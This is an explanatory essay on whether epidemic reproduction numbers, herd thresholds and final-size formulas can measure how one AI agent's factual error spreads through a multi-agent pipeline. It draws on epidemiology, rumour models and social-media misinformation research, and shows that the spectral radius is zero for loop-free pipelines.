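# Measuring how far one model's error spreads through a system of AI agents

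## What does it mean for an error to spread, and what do epidemic numbers count?

An AI agent is a language model, a program that generates text from the text it receives, that works in steps. At each step it reads inputs and produces messages, documents or calls to tools such as a search engine. Developers often join several agents into a team, so that one agent's output becomes another's input. This lets each agent specialise, but it also means that one agent's false statement can reach the others. Researchers who study this problem have borrowed terms from epidemiology, the study of how diseases spread through populations. The main one is the reproduction number, the average number of new cases that one case causes. How well it fits a system of agents depends on how we define a case and how we decide that one case caused another.

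### One wrong figure in a row of five agents

Five agents might produce a report on a company in stages. A research agent looks up sales figures, a calculation agent works out growth rates, a drafting agent writes the text, an editing agent revises it and an approving agent signs it off. This arrangement, in which each agent works from the output of earlier ones, is called a pipeline.

Suppose the company sold $32 million of goods two years ago and $40 million last year, but the research agent writes $48 million for last year. The calculation agent, which sees only the research notes, divides 48 by 32 and reports growth of 50% instead of 25%. The drafting agent writes that sales rose by half, and the editing agent moves that sentence to the top of the report. The approving agent has no access to the company's accounts. It finds the report consistent and approves it.

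The example is invented, but it closely resembles one in *The Hallucination Snowball* (Singh and Pawar, 2026). The researchers built a pipeline of researcher, analyst, writer and reviewer agents to work on American companies' financial filings. In their illustration, a cost figure for Boeing is given as $71.2 billion instead of the true $63.1 billion. The analyst uses the wrong figure to calculate a percentage increase, the writer turns the increase into a sentence about cost pressures, and the reviewer approves the result.

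A workflow graph represents such a system with a point for each agent and an arrow wherever one agent's output enters another's input. The five agents above form a line with four arrows. Other systems branch, or loop back when an approving agent can return a draft. Some systems also add, skip or rearrange steps as they run, so *From Static Templates to Dynamic Runtime Graphs* (Yue, Bhandari and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agent workflows, separates the reusable template that a designer specifies from the graph that a particular run uses. Anyone tracing an error needs the graph of the actual run, because an agent that the system skipped received no input.

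### Exposure, adoption and passing on

An agent is exposed to an error when it receives a message that contains the error. The exposed agent adopts the error when it asserts the error or relies on it. The agent passes the error on when its own output exposes another agent.

Being exposed to an error, adopting it and passing it on do not always happen together. The calculation agent might notice that $48 million conflicts with the quarterly totals and refuse to use it, so it is exposed to the error but does not adopt it. The approving agent can adopt the error without passing it on, since no agent reads its output. An editing agent that writes "the $48 million figure is wrong" exposes the approving agent to the number without adopting it itself.

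In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) handle these cases by defining an agent as having adopted a false claim if its output implies the claim, or if its conclusion would fail without the claim in the material it was working from. When they insert a known falsehood and track it, they don't count mentions that reject or negate it. Searching the messages for the number 48 instead could both overcount and undercount the spread. If a team's editor caught the mistake and discussed it at length, the search would count all those mentions as spread, but it would miss the sentence "sales rose by half" because the number is no longer in it.

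Exposed agents can also respond in more than two ways. In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) point out that an agent may reject, revise or adopt misleading information. The workflow then determines who receives the agent's response. *Estimation of Propagated Risk in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) distinguishes between a later agent repeating an upstream error, a later agent correcting it, and a wrong message displacing a previously correct answer.

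The adoption probability is the chance that one exposure leads to adoption. The first-generation count is the number of agents that adopt the error directly from the first agent to hold it. Downstream reach is the number, or share, of other agents that ever adopt it. In the row of five, the first-generation count cannot exceed one, because only the calculation agent reads the research notes, yet downstream reach can be four out of four. If only the arrows change, so that all four other agents read the research notes directly, and each adopts the error with probability one half, the expected first-generation count is two.

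### Reproduction number, herd threshold and final size

The standard starting point in epidemiology is the susceptible-infected-recovered model, or SIR model, which goes back to work by Kermack and McKendrick in 1927. Everyone in a closed population is either susceptible (able to catch the disease), infected and infectious, or recovered and immune. People move only in that order. Brouwer (2022), in *Why the Spectral Radius?*, an introduction for new modellers, sets out the two processes that move them. With S and I as the susceptible and infectious shares of the population:

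- new infections per day = β × S × I
- recoveries per day = γ × I

The transmission rate β is the number of people whom one infectious person would infect each day if everyone else were susceptible. It combines how often people meet with the chance that a meeting transmits the disease. The recovery rate γ fixes how long people stay infectious, on average 1/γ days. Multiplying infections per day by days gives the reproduction number at the start of an outbreak, which epidemiologists write R0:

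R0 = β / γ

If an infectious person infects an average of one person every two days (β = 0.5) and stays infectious for four days (γ = 0.25), R0 is 2.

Transmission carries over to agents fairly easily, with meetings becoming exposures and the chance of transmission becoming the adoption probability. Recovery is harder to translate, because an agent that writes one message and stops has no infectious period to measure in days. The Reed-Frost model is a closer match. *Basic stochastic transmission models and their inference* (Britton, 2018) describes a version in which cases arrive in generations and each case gets one chance to infect each susceptible individual, with probability p. Someone facing two cases therefore escapes both with probability (1 − p)². If an agent reads two messages containing the same error, and the adoption probability is one half for each, its chance of escape would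 be a quarter. This treats the two messages as independent, which is doubtful if the second seems to confirm the first.

R0 describes only the start of an outbreak. As people recover and become immune, more of an infectious person's contacts are with people who cannot catch the disease, and the reproduction number falls to R0 × S, where S is the fraction of the population still susceptible. With R0 = 2, the reproduction number is 1.5 when a quarter of the population is immune and exactly 1 when half is. Each generation of cases is larger than the last while the number is above 1, and smaller once it drops below 1.

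The herd threshold comes from the same product. If a share H of the population is immune beforehand, the outbreak begins with a reproduction number of R0 × (1 − H), and setting this equal to one gives

H = 1 − 1/R0

For R0 = 2, the threshold is 50%. HHMI's *Disease Spread Background*, a teaching page, gives measles an R0 of 12 to 18, which puts the threshold at about 92% to 94%. For agents, H would be the share that must resist an error for R to fall below one.

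People often confuse the herd threshold with the final size, the share of the population that catches the disease before the outbreak ends. Lin, Hamedmoghadam and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying indirect and direct vaccination effects arising in the SIR model*, give the equation for a population with no prior immunity:

Z = 1 − e^(−R0 × Z)

The final size Z appears on both sides of the equation because each person's risk depends on how many others fall ill. The term e^(−R0 × Z) is the chance of escaping infection from all of them. There is no simple formula for Z, but a computer can easily calculate it.

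| R0 | Herd threshold | Final size with no prior immunity |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 17% | 31% |
| 1.5 | 33% | 58% |
| 2 | 50% | 80% |
| 3 | 67% | 94% |

At R0 = 2, immunity in half the population prevents an outbreak, but an outbreak that starts with nobody immune continues past that threshold. When half the population has been infected, about 15% is still infectious. Each of these people infects fewer than one other on average, but there are enough of them to bring the total infected to about 80%. Epidemiologists call the excess over the threshold overshoot. Nguyen, Freedman and colleagues (2023) proved in *Fundamental bound on epidemic overshoot in the SIR model* that overshoot in this model never exceeds about 30% of the population, with the maximum at an R0 of roughly 2.15.

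### When cases are of different types

So far one case has been much like another. Agents differ: a research agent may have many readers and an approving agent none. Epidemiologists handle differences of this sort with a next-generation matrix, a table of how many new cases of each type one case of each type is expected to cause. Brouwer's example has adults and children:

| | Caused by one adult case | Caused by one child case |
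|---|---|---|
| New adult cases | 1.58 | 0.84 |
| New child cases | 0.14 | 1.72 |

An adult causes 1.72 new cases in total and a child 2.56, so the size of the next generation depends on the mix of adults and children who are ill now. One adult and one child cause 4.28 cases, a growth factor of 2.14. The factor for the following generation is 2.09. Over further generations, the factor approaches 2 as the mix approaches two adults for every child. At that mix, cases exactly double and the proportions stay the same, because two adults and one child cause four adult cases and two child cases.

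When there are several types, R means this long-run growth factor. It is the matrix's largest eigenvalue, also called its spectral radius. An eigenvalue is a number by which the matrix multiplies a particular mix of cases without changing the mix's proportions.

R can therefore differ from any count of who infected whom. In another of Brouwer's matrices, each case of one type causes 1.2 new cases, 0.8 of its own type and 0.4 of a second type. Each case of the second type causes only 0.7 new cases, all of its own type. The largest eigenvalue is 0.8, so the outbreak dies out even though cases of the first type cause more than one new case each. Li, Blakeley and Smith (2011) complain more broadly in *The Failure of R0* that the many methods of calculating R0 seldom agree and that few of them give the average number of secondary infections.

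Researchers who study AI agents have adopted both versions. *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) defines a reproduction number for hallucinations, the false statements that language models make up, as the expected number of further hallucinated contributions that one such statement generates. The hallucination fades if this number is below one and amplifies itself if it is above one. For its formal test of stability, the paper uses a spectral radius computed from a matrix of how much each agent contributes to every other agent's state.

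### What gives R its meaning

The formulas return a number for any table of values. That number has the same meaning as in epidemiology only if the population meets certain conditions, which a team of agents may not meet.

R0 is the expected number of people a case infects only if the population is large. Britton (2009) explains in *Stochastic epidemic models* that early contacts in a large community are almost all with different people who are still susceptible. In a small community, contacts soon reach people who already have the disease, and chance matters more. Britton gives a day care centre as an example of a place where a model with a single fixed outcome is unsuitable, and most agent teams are smaller than that.

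R also requires repeated contact. It is a growth factor per generation, so it needs a series of generations in which the newly infected meet others much as the first case did. The simple SIR model makes the stronger assumption that everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else. In the row of five agents, each agent writes once to one reader, and the process stops at the approving agent. Whether R still has any meaning on a graph without loops is a separate question.

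Someone has to count the cases, which is hard even with diseases. Delamater, Street and colleagues (2019), in *Complexity of the Basic Reproduction Number (R0)*, note that health officials rarely capture the early stage of an outbreak, when they could measure R0 best, so modellers nearly always estimate it afterwards. They cite a review that found feasible values for measles from 3.7 to 203.3 across different settings. Agents' messages are usually on record, which helps a great deal, but a person or another model still has to judge whether "sales rose by half" counts as a case of the $48 million error.

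Finally, new cases must come from existing cases. Britton writes that infectious diseases differ from others in that one person's health depends on another's. Suppose the company's own database contained the $48 million figure and all five agents looked it up there. All five would then have the error, but none would have caught it from another agent. This is common exposure, and an observer who saw only the five wrong outputs could easily mistake it for rapid spread. Yu and colleagues separate the two by giving the error to every agent that reads the shared input in some experiments and to a single agent in others.

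### What someone might want the number for

The exact value of R matters little to a user who wants a warning of growth, as long as the estimate falls on the correct side of one and arrives in time to act. Delamater and colleagues stress that R counts the new cases each case causes and does not measure how fast cases follow one another or how severe they are. A misplaced comma could therefore have the same R as a wrong dose of medicine.

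Early growth is not enough to forecast how far an outbreak will reach, because outbreaks that begin alike can end very differently. Johnson (2024), in *Epidemic modelling requires knowledge of the social network*, simulated epidemics among 10,000 individuals with an average of five contacts each. In one simulation, the contacts were placed at random and each had a 48% chance of transmitting the disease. In another, a few individuals had far more contacts than the rest, and the chance was 12%. Early growth was nearly the same, and anyone assuming random mixing would have estimated an R0 of about 2.4 from either. But the first epidemic infected about 88% of the population and the second 20%. In the second, the well-connected individuals caught the disease early, and once they recovered, it could no longer spread through them. In a system of AI agents, developers can learn the contact network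 by logging which agents read what.

The remaining use is to compare designs, for example to decide whether to give the approving agent access to the accounts or to let the drafting agent read the research notes directly. The values could be wrong for this purpose, as long as they rank the designs correctly. Delamater and colleagues write that a modeller comparing diseases must recalculate R0 for each under the same assumptions. Comparing two agent pipelines would likewise require introducing the same error at the same stage and using the same rule for what counts as adoption.

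## How well have reproduction numbers served research on misinformation?

Researchers have modelled rumours as epidemics for more than sixty years, and social media has since given them millions of recorded shares to test the models on. They could use a reproduction number to detect that a message is about to spread widely, forecast how far it will go, or compare it with other messages. Reproduction numbers have worked best for comparison. Forecasts have been fairly close when researchers had counts of how a message travelled. Early warnings have been poor, partly because some rumours can spread without crossing a threshold.

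### Why a rumour can spread without a threshold

Goffman and Newill noted the similarity between infection and the spread of information in 1964. In *Communication and Epidemic Processes* (1967), they argued that epidemic theory applies to any process that transmits information within a population, even if its members are not human. Daley and Kendall were more cautious in *Epidemics and Rumours* (1964). They pointed out that rumour models can differ in what makes people start and stop spreading the rumour, and that the results may differ qualitatively from those of an epidemic.

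Their own model is an example. As *Stochastic rumors on random trees* (2021) describes it, the population consists of ignorants, who have not heard the rumour, spreaders, who pass it on, and stiflers, who know it but have stopped. In a simplified version by Maki and Thompson, a spreader contacts people at random. An ignorant who hears the rumour becomes a spreader. If the person contacted already knows it, the spreader loses interest and becomes a stifler. With X and Y as the shares of ignorants and spreaders, and one contact per spreader per hour:

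- new spreaders per hour = X × Y
- spreaders who stop per hour = (1 − X) × Y

In the SIR model, patients recover at a fixed rate γ, however many other people are ill. Here spreaders stop at a rate that depends on how many people already know the rumour, and at the start almost nobody does. When one person in a thousand knows it, a spreader tells 999 people for every contact that makes them lose interest. Halving the number of contacts doesn't prevent the rumour from spreading, because spreaders then tell people and lose interest at half the rate. So the rumour always takes off, however few people start it, which *Propagation of opinions on a network* (2026) calls a "hair-trigger effect".

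The number of spreaders grows until half the population knows the rumour. *The Maximum Proportion of Spreaders in Stochastic Rumor Models* (Lebensztayn and Rodriguez, 2025) proves that in a large population the spreaders peak at 1 − ln 2, or about 31%. After that, most contacts are with people who already know, and the rumour dies out before reaching everyone. Sudbury showed that about 20.3% never hear it. *The Proportion of the Population Never Hearing a Rumour* (Duan, 2020) extends this result to more persistent spreaders, who give up only after several failed attempts. The share who never hear the rumour falls exponentially with that number of attempts.

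The rumour reaches 80% of people, the same share that an SIR epidemic with R0 = 2 infects, because the two models give the same equation for the final size. It is therefore impossible to tell from the final count alone which process produced it. Halving everyone's contacts would end the epidemic, but the rumour would still reach 80% of people, taking twice as long.

Daley and Kendall's model has no threshold because of how it assumes spreaders stop. If spreaders also got bored at a fixed rate, as patients recover, a threshold would return, because the rumour would grow only if early spreaders told people faster than they got bored. Researchers therefore need to know why spreaders stop before treating R = 1 as a warning line. An AI agent that writes one message and halts is like the patient in this respect. An agent in an open-ended group discussion may be closer to Daley and Kendall's spreader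 if it drops a point once the others have made it.

### Warnings from growth curves

The best-known reproduction numbers for social media come from *The COVID-19 Social Media Infodemic* (2020). Cinelli, Quattrociocchi and colleagues collected about 1.3 million posts and 7.5 million comments about the new virus from five platforms, dated 1 January to 14 February 2020. They treated a user who posted about the virus as infected and estimated R0 for each platform. They wrote that an R0 above one would indicate the possibility of an "infodemic", a harmful flood of information.

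They had no record of who had prompted whom to post. What they had was the total number of users who had posted by each day, and they fitted two models to that curve by least squares, which means adjusting a model's parameters until the squared gaps between its curve and the data are as small as possible in total. The results, as 5% to 95% ranges, were:

| Platform | R0 from the exponential model | R0 from the SIR model |
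|---|---|---|
| Gab | 1.42–1.52 | 2.2–2.5 |
| Reddit | 1.44–1.51 | 2.4–2.8 |
| YouTube | 1.56–1.70 | 3.2–3.5 |
| Twitter | 1.65–2.06 | 4.0–5.1 |
| Instagram | 2.02–2.64 | 110–160 |

In the exponential model, the number of authors by day t is

[R0 / (1 + d)^t]^t

where d is a damping factor that slows growth over time. Without damping this is simply R0^t, so R0 is the factor by which the number of authors grows in a day. That equals the number of people whom one author infects only if passing the topic on takes exactly one day.

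The SIR model has a different weakness, which is that early growth alone does not determine R0. Early growth depends on the difference between the transmission rate β and the recovery rate γ, while R0 is their ratio. Growth of 0.25 per day fits both β = 0.5 with γ = 0.25, which gives an R0 of 2, and β = 0.3 with γ = 0.05, which gives an R0 of 6. Epidemiologists can estimate γ separately by observing how long patients stay infectious. Cinelli and colleagues had no such observation for people who post, so they had to infer both rates from the later shape of the curve. On Instagram the number of new authors jumped, and the fit produced an R0 above 100. Cinelli and colleagues call this value unrealistic and say that standard epidemic models cannot explain the jump.

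Common exposure to the news might explain it. Posting behaviour changed on all five platforms around 20 January, the day the World Health Organization issued its first situation report. The fit counts users who post after reading the news as if they had caught the topic from other users.

The reproduction numbers were of little use as a warning. All of them were above one, which was inevitable at least for the exponential model. A cumulative count never falls, so the equation gives a value above one for any topic, harmless or not, that more than one person has posted about.

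Reproduction numbers are also easy to misread. Shahi, Dirkson and Majchrzak (2020), in *An Exploratory Study of COVID-19 Misinformation on Twitter*, cite the range of 4.0 to 5.1 for Twitter and remark in a footnote that misinformation about the virus is, curiously, more infectious than the virus. But the estimate covered all kinds of posts about COVID-19, including true ones. Cinelli and colleagues compared reliable and questionable sources using simple counts instead, which were more informative. The numbers of posts linking to the two kinds of source grew together on each platform they checked. But on Gab, a lightly moderated platform with a largely far-right user base, a questionable post drew about four times as many reactions as a reliable one, while on Twitter the two drew about the same.

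Even a curve that reflects real person-to-person spread can mislead if some people have many more contacts than others. In Johnson's uneven network, people had five contacts on average and a 12% chance of infecting each one. The first person was therefore expected to infect only 0.6 others, but the outbreak grew as if R0 were about 2.4.

The explanation is that contacts lead to well-connected people. Suppose nine people each know only a tenth person, who knows all nine. The average person has 1.8 contacts. But if we pick one of the nine friendships at random and then pick one of the two friends, that friend has five contacts on average, because half the time it is the tenth person. An infection follows contacts in the same way. Johnson gives the expected number of new cases per case in the second generation as

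R1 = (⟨k²⟩ / ⟨k⟩ − 1) × β

where ⟨k⟩ is the average number of contacts, ⟨k²⟩ is the average of its square and β is here the chance of infecting one contact. The subtraction removes the contact from whom the infection came. The square gives heavy weight to the few people with very many contacts, and social media has accounts with millions of followers. On the most uneven networks that Johnson simulated, there was a range in which doubling the estimated R0 raised the share infected by barely a fifth.

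### Forecasts of reach

Advertisers had more success with values below one. An epidemic usually starts from a single case, so a disease with R below one soon disappears. A company can buy its first cases. If an advertisement reaches N people directly and each person reached brings in R more on average, the total is N + N × R + N × R² and so on. For R below one this adds up to

total reach = N / (1 − R)

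The formula appears in *Viral Marketing for the Real World*, a 2007 Harvard Business Review article by Duncan Watts and Jonah Peretti. When R = 0.5, sharing doubles a campaign's audience even though the campaign is not viral. At the same R, sharing would also double the audience of a false claim broadcast to millions on television.

Watts, Peretti and Frumin (2016), in a longer paper of the same title, report data from campaigns that used software to track who had invited whom. None of the tracked campaigns kept R above one. But the paper's values of R equal one minus the number of seeds (the people reached directly) divided by the final total. That is the formula rearranged, so it fits the data whatever happened. The counts for each step of sharing allow a proper test, in which we calculate R from the first step alone and forecast the rest:

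| Campaign | Seeds | R from final total | R from first step | Extra people forecast from first step | Extra people reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hurricane Katrina appeal | 7,064 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 21,200 | 23,544 |
| Gun control petition | 22,582 | 0.58 | 0.47 | 20,300 | 31,590 |
| Tide detergent | 960,954 | 0.041 | 0.036 | 36,000 | 40,679 |

The forecasts are 10% too low for the appeal, 12% too low for the detergent and 36% too low for the petition. The first two are good for a one-line formula. All three are too low because people who heard from a friend passed the message on more often than the seeds did. In the detergent campaign, each seed brought in 0.036 people on average, and each of those recruits brought in 0.14. Watts and colleagues expected such differences and treated a constant R as a simplification.

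Their other data set is harder to interpret. Seven advertisements on the Huffington Post, a news site, drew 30,000 paid views and about 189,000 extra ones, which gives an overall R of 0.86. One of the seven reached 0.97. The extra views came from both free publicity and sharing, and we can't separate the two without counts for each step. A single link on a popular website might have produced most of the extra views.

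The average number of new sharers per participant can't show whether a post spread by broadcast or from person to person. Suppose 100 people share one post directly from a celebrity's account, while another post passes from its author along a chain of 100 people, one at a time. Each has 101 participants and 100 shares, so the average is 0.99 in both cases, although nobody got the first post from an ordinary user. Sharad Goel and colleagues, including Watts, proposed a measure called structural virality to distinguish the two kinds of spread. It is the average distance, in steps of sharing, between two participants, which is just under 2 for the celebrity's post and 34 for the chain.

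Broadcasting turned out to be the norm. A cascade is all the sharing that descends from one original post. In MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Myth About Viral Marketing*, Goel said that fewer than 4% of the cascades in one of his team's studies went more than one step beyond the first adopter. Epidemic models usually leave out broadcasts. Shahi and colleagues note that these models assume spread is largely or wholly from peer to peer.

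*Characterizing Information Propagation in Social Media with Branching Processes* (Luo, Hu and Sun, 2026) uses complete chains of reposts about a talent show, a film and a criminal case from Weibo, a Chinese platform similar to Twitter. Luo and colleagues divided the number of reposts in each generation by the number in the generation before. After the first few generations, the ratio settled at an average of 0.69 for the show, 0.75 for the film and 0.57 for the case. All are below one, even though the three topics together drew more than 60 million reposts. Original posts were much more likely to attract reposts than later ones, so the researchers gave original posts a separate distribution. Simulated cascades then had a similar range of sizes to the real ones. However, the model's parameters came from the same cascades, so the match shows that the description is consistent but not that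 it could have predicted anything.

In *Infectivity enhances prediction of viral cascades in Twitter*, Li, Cranmer and colleagues (2019) used the first stage of each cascade to estimate how infectious the information was. Adding these estimates improved predictions of which cascades would go viral. Infectiousness was one input to the prediction, a more modest role than determining the final size by formula.

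The SIR model relies more heavily on R, and researchers have criticized the results. Sikosana, Maudsley-Barton and Ajao (2026), in *Integrating Persuasion Theory into the Epidemiological Modelling of Health Misinformation Spread*, write that the model unrealistically predicts near-universal exposure to misinformation once R0 exceeds one. The model does predict this at high values. An R0 of 4 to 5, as Cinelli and colleagues estimated for Twitter, implies that 98% to 99% of the susceptible population eventually posts, but an R0 of 1.2 implies that only 31% does.

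Their own basic model, for example, adds three groups: people who are susceptible to misinformation, people who are spreading it and people who no longer spread it. The equations for these groups are those of an ordinary SIR model with the groups renamed, and they have no link to the disease in the other half of the model. Fitted to about 360,000 tweets of COVID-19 misinformation from March to July 2020, they give a transmission rate of 0.204 and a recovery rate of 0.139, so R0 is about 1.47. The standard final-size equation then gives 56%, exactly the share that the new model predicts, so the extra groups did not reduce the predicted reach.

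Sikosana and colleagues' main addition is a transmission rate that changes over time with three features of each day's posts: their emotional tone, the likes and shares they drew, and their length, which stands in for the effort of reading them. This draws on a theory of persuasion in which people judge a message either by careful thought or by surface cues. The model's typical error on the COVID-19 tweets fell by 5.5%. That is a small gain, given that a more flexible model nearly always fits better and the researchers measured the error on the same tweets they used to fit the model. On posts from a health forum, where the three features hardly varied, the model behaved like one with a fixed rate. The fitted effect of likes and shares was also negative, as if popular posts spread less. The researchers suggest moderation or the timing of reactions as possible reasons, and list further checks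 they had not yet run.

### Comparing true and false news

R has been most useful in explaining a difference between true and false news. In 2018, Vosoughi, Roy and Aral published a study of about 126,000 rumours that had circulated on Twitter over 11 years and that fact-checkers had judged true or false. According to *False Information on Web and Social Media* (2018), a survey of the field, the study found that false rumours reached more people than true ones, and faster. Their chains of retweets were longer, and more users took part at a given step. The top 1% of false tweets reached over 1,000 users, which true ones rarely did.

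The differences in shape between true and false cascades in these results seem to come mostly from differences in size. Larger cascades tend to be both longer and broader, whatever their content. *Comparing information diffusion mechanisms by matching on cascade size* (Juul and Ugander, 2021) used the same data to compare true and false cascades of equal size, and nearly all the differences in shape disappeared. If a true and a false story had each reached 100 people, the pattern of sharing no longer showed which was which. The original results are therefore weak evidence that false news depends on long chains of gullible users, which platforms could have countered by flagging posts that had been reshared many times.

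This is what we would expect if false news differed only in its reproduction number. Suppose that the number of new sharers each sharer brings in follows a Poisson distribution, the usual one for counts of independent chance events, with mean R. The probability of a particular cascade with n participants is then

e^(−R × n) × R^(n − 1) × a factor that depends only on the cascade's shape

R appears only in combination with n, so raising R makes large cascades more common, but among cascades of 100 people every shape is as likely as before. This result does not hold for every model of spread, and Juul and Ugander work out conditions under which it does. Matching cascades by size can still reveal differences in shape, which they found when they compared cascades of videos, pictures, news and petitions this way.

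Ugander explained the finding's practical consequences to Stanford News in *The best way to counter fake news is to limit person-to-person spread* (2021). Restricting accounts with many followers, or flagging long chains, would slow true and false news equally. Ugander preferred measures that make false news less infectious, such as prompting users to think about accuracy before they share. Psychologists had found that such prompts reduced the sharing of false news but not true news.

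Twitter attributes every retweet to the original poster, so researchers have to infer who retweeted from whom. *Information diffusion assumptions can distort our understanding of social network dynamics* (2024) warns that this inference takes many assumptions and that the scope for error grows with the size of the cascade. Errors that affect true and false cascades alike should distort comparisons between them less than they distort estimates of chain length, but they could still hide a small difference in shape.

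A single R may also be too simple. *Mechanisms of True and False Rumor Sharing in Social Media* (2022) looked at individual retweets instead of whole cascades and controlled for cascade size. False rumours' advantage in attracting retweets grew with distance down the chain and shrank as the rumour aged. So false news is more infectious overall, but how much more changes as it spreads.

### Do people catch beliefs?

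Some critics reject the comparison with disease altogether. Felix Simon and Chico Camargo argue in *Autopsy of a Metaphor* (2021) that the word "infodemic" makes people seem like passive victims of information, when in fact they select it, interpret it and use it for their own purposes. Sacha Altay and colleagues similarly argue in *Misinformation on Misinformation* (2023) that people do not believe everything they see, and that they share things for reasons other than belief, such as finding them funny. Someone who already distrusts vaccines may look for stories that confirm the suspicion.

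This creates two problems for R. If sharing doesn't imply belief, counting shares is a poor way to count cases. If people seek a claim out, some new cases don't come from existing ones, so making posts more or less infectious wouldn't change them. It also casts doubt on plans to "vaccinate" a population with advance warnings until too few believers remain for a falsehood to spread.

Modellers can answer that a reproduction number needs only a probability that exposure leads to sharing, which can be defined whether people share passively or by deliberate choice. Alvarez-Zuzek, La Cava and colleagues (2024) model this choice in *Quantifying the impact of persuasiveness, cautiousness and prior beliefs in (mis)information sharing*. In their model, a person who sees a headline starts out leaning towards or against sharing it, then gathers evidence until they reach a decision. They fitted the model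 to answers and response times from an earlier experiment in which people said whether they would share each of 24 headlines. People began with a slight leaning towards sharing, which was stronger for misleading headlines, and further thought pushed them away from sharing.

The team then placed such decision-makers on networks resembling X, Mastodon and Facebook, where each person who shares an item exposes their neighbours to it. They could still derive a threshold between viral and non-viral content, which now depends on people's initial leaning, their caution and how persuasive the content is. On the network resembling X, limiting the most connected users' follower counts contained the spread. Ugander's objection would apply here too, since the limit would also hold back accurate news.

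Another reply is that reproduction numbers are useful even when the mechanism of spread is clearly different from infection. *The power of a good idea* applies epidemic models to the adoption of Feynman diagrams, drawings physicists use to organise calculations about particles, in three scientific communities. Unlike an infection, this technique has to be learned deliberately. The aim was to estimate rates of spread, narrow down the possible explanations and see how the same idea fares in different environments.

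I think these replies answer the complaint about choice but not the one about people seeking out claims. In the model of Alvarez-Zuzek and colleagues, everyone decides by the same rule and encounters news only when someone they are connected to shares it, so the model leaves out people who search for a claim.

### When the number helped

The useful results came from data on how messages had passed between people. Watts and colleagues could test a forecast because their software counted each step of sharing separately, and Juul and Ugander had reconstructed cascades. Cinelli and colleagues had only totals over time, and no fitting method could determine from those totals whether users had influenced one another or had read the same news.

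Measuring the first source separately from later sharers also helped. A mailing list or a celebrity's post can reach a very different audience from an ordinary share. In the detergent campaign, an R calculated from the seeds would have understated how readily later recipients passed the message on. For the Weibo posts, an R calculated from the originals would have overstated later spread, because the originals attracted far more reposts than later shares did.

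Comparisons need one definition of R throughout, because the choice can change the results considerably. For the Weibo data, Luo and colleagues report both the ratio between successive generations and a basic reproduction number, which is the average number of further reposts that each repost attracts. The basic reproduction number is 0.25 for the talent show and 0.18 for both the film and the criminal case. Only reposts of reposts add to this average, so it equals the share of reposts that did not come directly from an original post. This means that 75% to 82% of all reposts were direct, which can't be inferred from the ratios of 0.57 to 0.75 for later generations. The film spread best by the ratio between generations, but the talent show spread best by the basic reproduction number.

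## What happens to the reproduction number when a pipeline has no loop?

Developers of an agent system can calculate R before anything has spread because they know which agent reads which, whereas researchers who study social media have to estimate it from records of what people shared. The workflow graph and an adoption probability for each arrow give the next-generation matrix K, and R is its largest eigenvalue. If the graph has no loop, R is zero, even if every agent adopts every error it receives.

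### Why the answer is always zero

Take the five agents that write the company report, and suppose each adopts an error from the agent before it with probability 0.9. K is then:

| | Research agent has the error | Calculation agent has it | Drafting agent has it | Editing agent has it | Approving agent has it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research agent adopts | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Calculation agent adopts | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
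| Drafting agent adopts | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Editing agent adopts | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Approving agent adopts | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |

Multiplying K by itself gives the expected adoptions two steps later, so K² has entries of 0.81 for agents two places apart. K⁴ has a single nonzero entry, 0.9⁴ = 0.656, which is the chance that the research agent's error reaches the approving agent. K⁵ contains only zeros, because no agent reads the approving agent's output.

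The same thing happens on any graph without loops. Each entry of Kⁿ adds up the routes of exactly n arrows from one agent to another. A route that visited the same agent twice would contain a loop, so with N agents the longest possible route has N − 1 arrows, and K^N is zero. If λ is an eigenvalue of K, then K multiplies some mix of cases by λ, and K^N multiplies that mix by λ^N. Since K^N is zero, λ must be zero too. *Trophic structure predicts seizure propagation in brain network models* (Kissack, Drysdale and Johnson, 2026) gives this proof for graphs whose arrows all have weight one, and the proof also works when the weights are probabilities.

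R is zero in a pipeline with no loop, whatever the adoption probabilities are. At 0.9 per hop, the error has a 66% chance of reaching the approving agent, and on average it affects 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + 0.656 = 3.10 of the four later agents. At 0.1 per hop, that chance is 0.01%. In both cases, a developer who relied on the herd threshold would conclude that no agent needs to check anything, since R is already below one.

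Xie and colleagues propose a warning criterion proportional to a spectral radius. They ran a calibration test on a one-way chain of five real agents, and coverage of a planted codeword reached 92% even though the criterion is zero for that chain.

R fails here because it is a long-run growth factor, and the row of five has only four generations after the first case. *Broken detailed balance and entropy production in directed networks* makes the more general point that one-way connections can let a small disturbance grow for a while in a system that eventually returns to rest, and that the leading eigenvalue cannot explain this growth. If ten analysts read the research agent's notes and each adopts an error with probability one half, one case leads to five more on average in a single step, but R is still zero.

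Some papers on agents state conditions that exclude pipelines without loops. In *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks*, Niu, Shu and Zhao (2026) derive a threshold for false claims "subject to the usual irreducibility condition", which means that an error in any agent can eventually reach any other. Another of their theorems requires every agent to have at least one reader. This guarantees a loop, because anyone following the arrows would always have a next agent to go to and would eventually return to one they had already visited.

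The choice between the two measures in *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* also matters. In the row of five, every agent except the last would generate 0.9 further errors on average, but the spectral radius would be zero. One developer could therefore report an R of 0.9 and another an R of 0 for the same pipeline.

### A chain with the lowest spectral radius and the most error

Parks and Alharthi (2026), in *Predictive Maps of Multi-Agent Reasoning*, tested whether spectral quantities predict which arrangement of agents works best. The agents had to update a small record twelve times according to fixed rules. In the chain, twelve agents did one step each. In the star, four agents proposed each update and a judge combined their proposals. In the mesh, four agents criticised one another's proposals and then voted. Every agent used the small model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and each arrangement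 ran 100 times.

The chain had the smallest spectral radius but the largest cumulative error, which is the gap between the recorded number and the correct one, added up over all twelve steps. This error averaged 2,094 for the chain, 1,241 for the mesh and 1,184 for the star. Parks and Alharthi attribute the difference to small mistakes that each agent introduces. A chain passes these on, while the other arrangements average over four agents, which in their model should halve the error. The chain's measured error was 1.7 to 1.8 times that of the other arrangements.

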